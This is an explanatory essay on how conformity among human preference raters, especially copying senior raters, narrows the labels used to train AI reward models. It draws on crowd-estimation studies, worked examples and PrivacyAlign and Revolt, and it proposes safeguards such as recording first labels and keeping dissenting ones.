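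Newcomers could therefore slowly correct a project's taste if it is far from their own. But the newcomers in these experiments joined and stayed regardless of their opinions. A rating company weakens that correction if it promotes the raters who agree most with the project's taste and removes those who agree least.

### Agreement without accuracy

People's answers can converge even when nobody rewards them for agreeing. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. Each student estimated every answer five times, alone in a cubicle. Between estimates, they saw nothing, the group's average, or everyone's estimates, depending on the condition. They earned money only for getting close to the truth and didn't learn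 the correct answer until the end.

In a study by Lorenz and colleagues, students' estimates moved closer together when they could see others' estimates, but the groups' collective estimates didn't become significantly more accurate. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the groups' estimates, so an outsider relying on the range of estimates would have been more likely to miss it. Yet the students became more confident. These effects were weaker on easier questions. The researchers expect stronger herding on matters of opinion, but they didn't test that.

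They explain the result with an identity, in which each term is a squared distance:

average individual error = collective error + diversity.

Suppose the right score for a response is 4 and three raters give it 3, 5 and 7. Their mean is 5, so the collective squared error is 1. The diversity, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is about 2.67, and the average individual squared error is about 3.67. If the raters talk and all settle on 5, the diversity falls to 0 and the average individual error falls to 1. The raters look more accurate on average, but the collective error is still 1, so the company's estimate of the response's quality is no better than before.

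When raters choose between two responses, their pooled answer can get worse even as individual raters improve. The table assumes that raters working alone find the better response on 80% of clear pairs, that the senior rater finds it on 85%, and that everyone's own errors are independent.

| How often raters adopt the senior rater's answer | Each rater is right | Two raters agree | Majority of five raters is right |
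|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 68% | 94% |
| On half of pairs | 82.5% | 77.5% | 89% |
| Always | 85% | 100% | 85% |

Copying does similar damage to a reward model, which in effect pools raters' labels on many similar pairs.

On contestable pairs, agreement can rise because raters lean more heavily toward one kind of answer. If each rater independently chooses the apologetic reply 60% of the time, two raters agree 52% of the time. If each chooses it 90% of the time, they agree 82% of the time, even if users are still split 60 to 40. Cohen's kappa would be 0 in both cases.

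*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of the difference, in a dataset of human judgments about what AI agents reveal when they act for a user. Annotators agreed 75.8% of the time on whether a response left out relevant information. But they marked only 16.5% of responses as doing so, and two people marking responses at random at that rate would agree about 72% of the time, so the kappa was 0.12.

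When minority preferences are lost, the reward model also learns less about how preferences depend on context. Suppose 80% of users want an apology in a reply to a complaint, but only 40% want one in a reminder about a late payment. With honest labels, the apologetic version would score 1.39 points higher than the alternative in complaints and 0.41 points lower in reminders. If raters conform to a senior colleague who always likes apologies, and choose them 90% of the time in both cases, it scores 2.20 points higher in both. The chatbot then learns to apologise in reminders, although most users don't want that. The developer also can't tell from the labels where users disagree and might be given a choice.

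### The case for a shared standard

People who train raters have good reasons to want them to agree. If raters are evenly divided over whether a chatbot should apologize, training on their labels won't push it toward either choice, and a user might get a long apology one day and none the next. A company may reasonably want a consistent voice, and if it employs raters to apply its designers' judgment, adopting the designers' taste is part of the job.

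Senior raters also often know more. A new rater may be impressed by a fluent answer that cites a study, while a senior rater has learned to check whether the study exists. Experience can improve taste too. Someone who has read thousands of responses may know how tiresome a cheerful opening line becomes, and regular users may come to agree. But senior raters may also be tired of phrases that ordinary users hardly notice, and only users' opinions can show whether they share a senior rater's dislike.

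In the table, the senior rater is more accurate than any individual rater but less accurate than the majority of five. Having every rater copy the senior rater would improve the pooled labels only if the senior rater were right more than 94% of the time. That is plausible for a doctor who reviews generalists' labels on medical questions, but less so for a rater with six more months of experience than the people they review.

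Concentrated influence can also help when some people's independent answers are wildly wrong. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. In their model, a group's estimate is

ω × (one person's estimate) + (1 − ω) × (the average of all n estimates),

where ω measures that person's extra influence. A higher ω tended to help when a few people's guesses were far too large, because an influential individual is unlikely to be one of those few and so pulls the group away from their errors. When the guesses were more evenly spread, concentrated influence made the group less accurate.

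A label that just says A or B can't be wildly wrong in that sense, so preference raters probably gain little from this effect, but they can lose a lot of independent information. If all n people's errors are independent and equally variable, the variance of the group's estimate, relative to one person's, is ω² + (1 − ω²)/n. With 50 raters and an ω of one third, the estimate is as precise as one from about eight independent raters, and adding raters could never raise that above nine.

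Discussion works better when it brings out reasons and nobody has to give way. In *Revolt* (Joseph Chang, Saleema Amershi and Ece Kamar, 2017), a method for crowd labeling, workers first label items independently. If they disagree about an item, they explain their labels, then use the explanations to sort the disputed items into groups. The person who commissioned the work decides how to label each group. In experiments, this produced high-quality labels without detailed guidelines, though it cost more than ordinary labeling. A version in which workers collaborated was more accurate and cheaper than one in which they didn't.

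Workers in *Revolt* judged whether items belonged in a category, not which response was better, but the method suits contestable pairs. Raters who disagree about apologies would write down why, and the project team would see the disputed pairs as a group and could set one rule for all of them. No rater would have to persuade or bully another. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Schaekermann and colleagues found that discussion between workers can raise accuracy, but that whether they can resolve a disagreement depends partly on the reasons for it. A company that requires consensus on every pair treats all disagreements as resolvable.

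### Recording the rater's own judgment first

The simplest protection is to save each rater's label before they see anyone else's opinion. Tamber and colleagues did this with 599 annotators, who each judged only about six pairs. Annotators recorded their preference, marked whether each response leaked or omitted information, and explained their reasons. They then saw an AI-written comparison, which listed the information in each response without judging whether it was appropriate to share. Afterwards they could revise their answers, for example if they had overlooked a phone number in a long message.

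A rating platform could do the same with reviewers' verdicts and keep both versions of the label. But this protects raters' judgment only on the current pair. A rater who has spent three months reading one senior rater's explanations will still be influenced by them when giving a first label on the next pair. The PrivacyAlign annotators hardly faced this risk because they did so few pairs and saw such a neutral comparison.

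To detect slow drift in senior raters' taste, a company could have every new rater label the same 100 contestable pairs on their first day, before any training, and have senior raters label those pairs every few months. If newcomers choose the apologetic reply 55% of the time while senior raters go from 60% to 85%, the senior raters' taste is drifting away from the newcomers'. The company would still have to find out which group users agree with.

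### Who checks the senior raters

Rotating reviewers exposes raters to more than one taste and makes each reviewer harder to predict. It does little if the reviewers were all promoted through the same process, since they may have the same taste.

An independent panel, like the one in the feedback experiment proposed earlier, could check the reviewers more directly by labeling a small sample of the pairs they review. The company could also stop rewarding raters for sharing their reviewer's taste by choosing reviewers for their accuracy on clear pairs and the quality of their reasons.

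An AI model can audit raters' explanations without enforcing a human reviewer's preferences. Tamber and colleagues had a language model score how specific each explanation was and flag poor ones. The researchers manually reviewed annotators with many flags and, if they confirmed the problem, removed those annotators and all their annotations. However, a single model applies the same standard to everyone, so if it is biased toward a certain writing style, rotating reviewers can't balance that out. Manual review can correct unfair flags, but it can't catch weak explanations that the model doesn't flag.

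AI models can also narrow the range of opinions before anyone labels a pair. Tamber and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of three AI judges agreed that one response was better, which probably excluded many contestable pairs. Their annotators agreed 78.1% of the time, and would probably have agreed less without that filter.

### Keeping dissenting labels

A platform that overwrites a rejected label loses the record of the disagreement. It could instead store the rater's first label, the reviewer's verdict and any revision, with the reasons for each. A developer could then train on the first labels for matters of taste and on the corrected ones for matters of fact. If the developer later decided that its chatbot apologised too much, it could retrain the reward model on the stored labels without hiring new raters.

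Some dissenting labels are mistakes, and stored reasons help to identify them. A person can check a reason like "the refund amount is wrong", while "the apology sounds fake" is an opinion worth counting. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes combining people's estimates in a way that accounts for how strongly each person resists others' opinions. That could help on factual pairs if the people who hold out are the ones who know the answer. On matters of taste, it would give extra weight to stubborn raters, who may be no more typical of users than the senior rater is.
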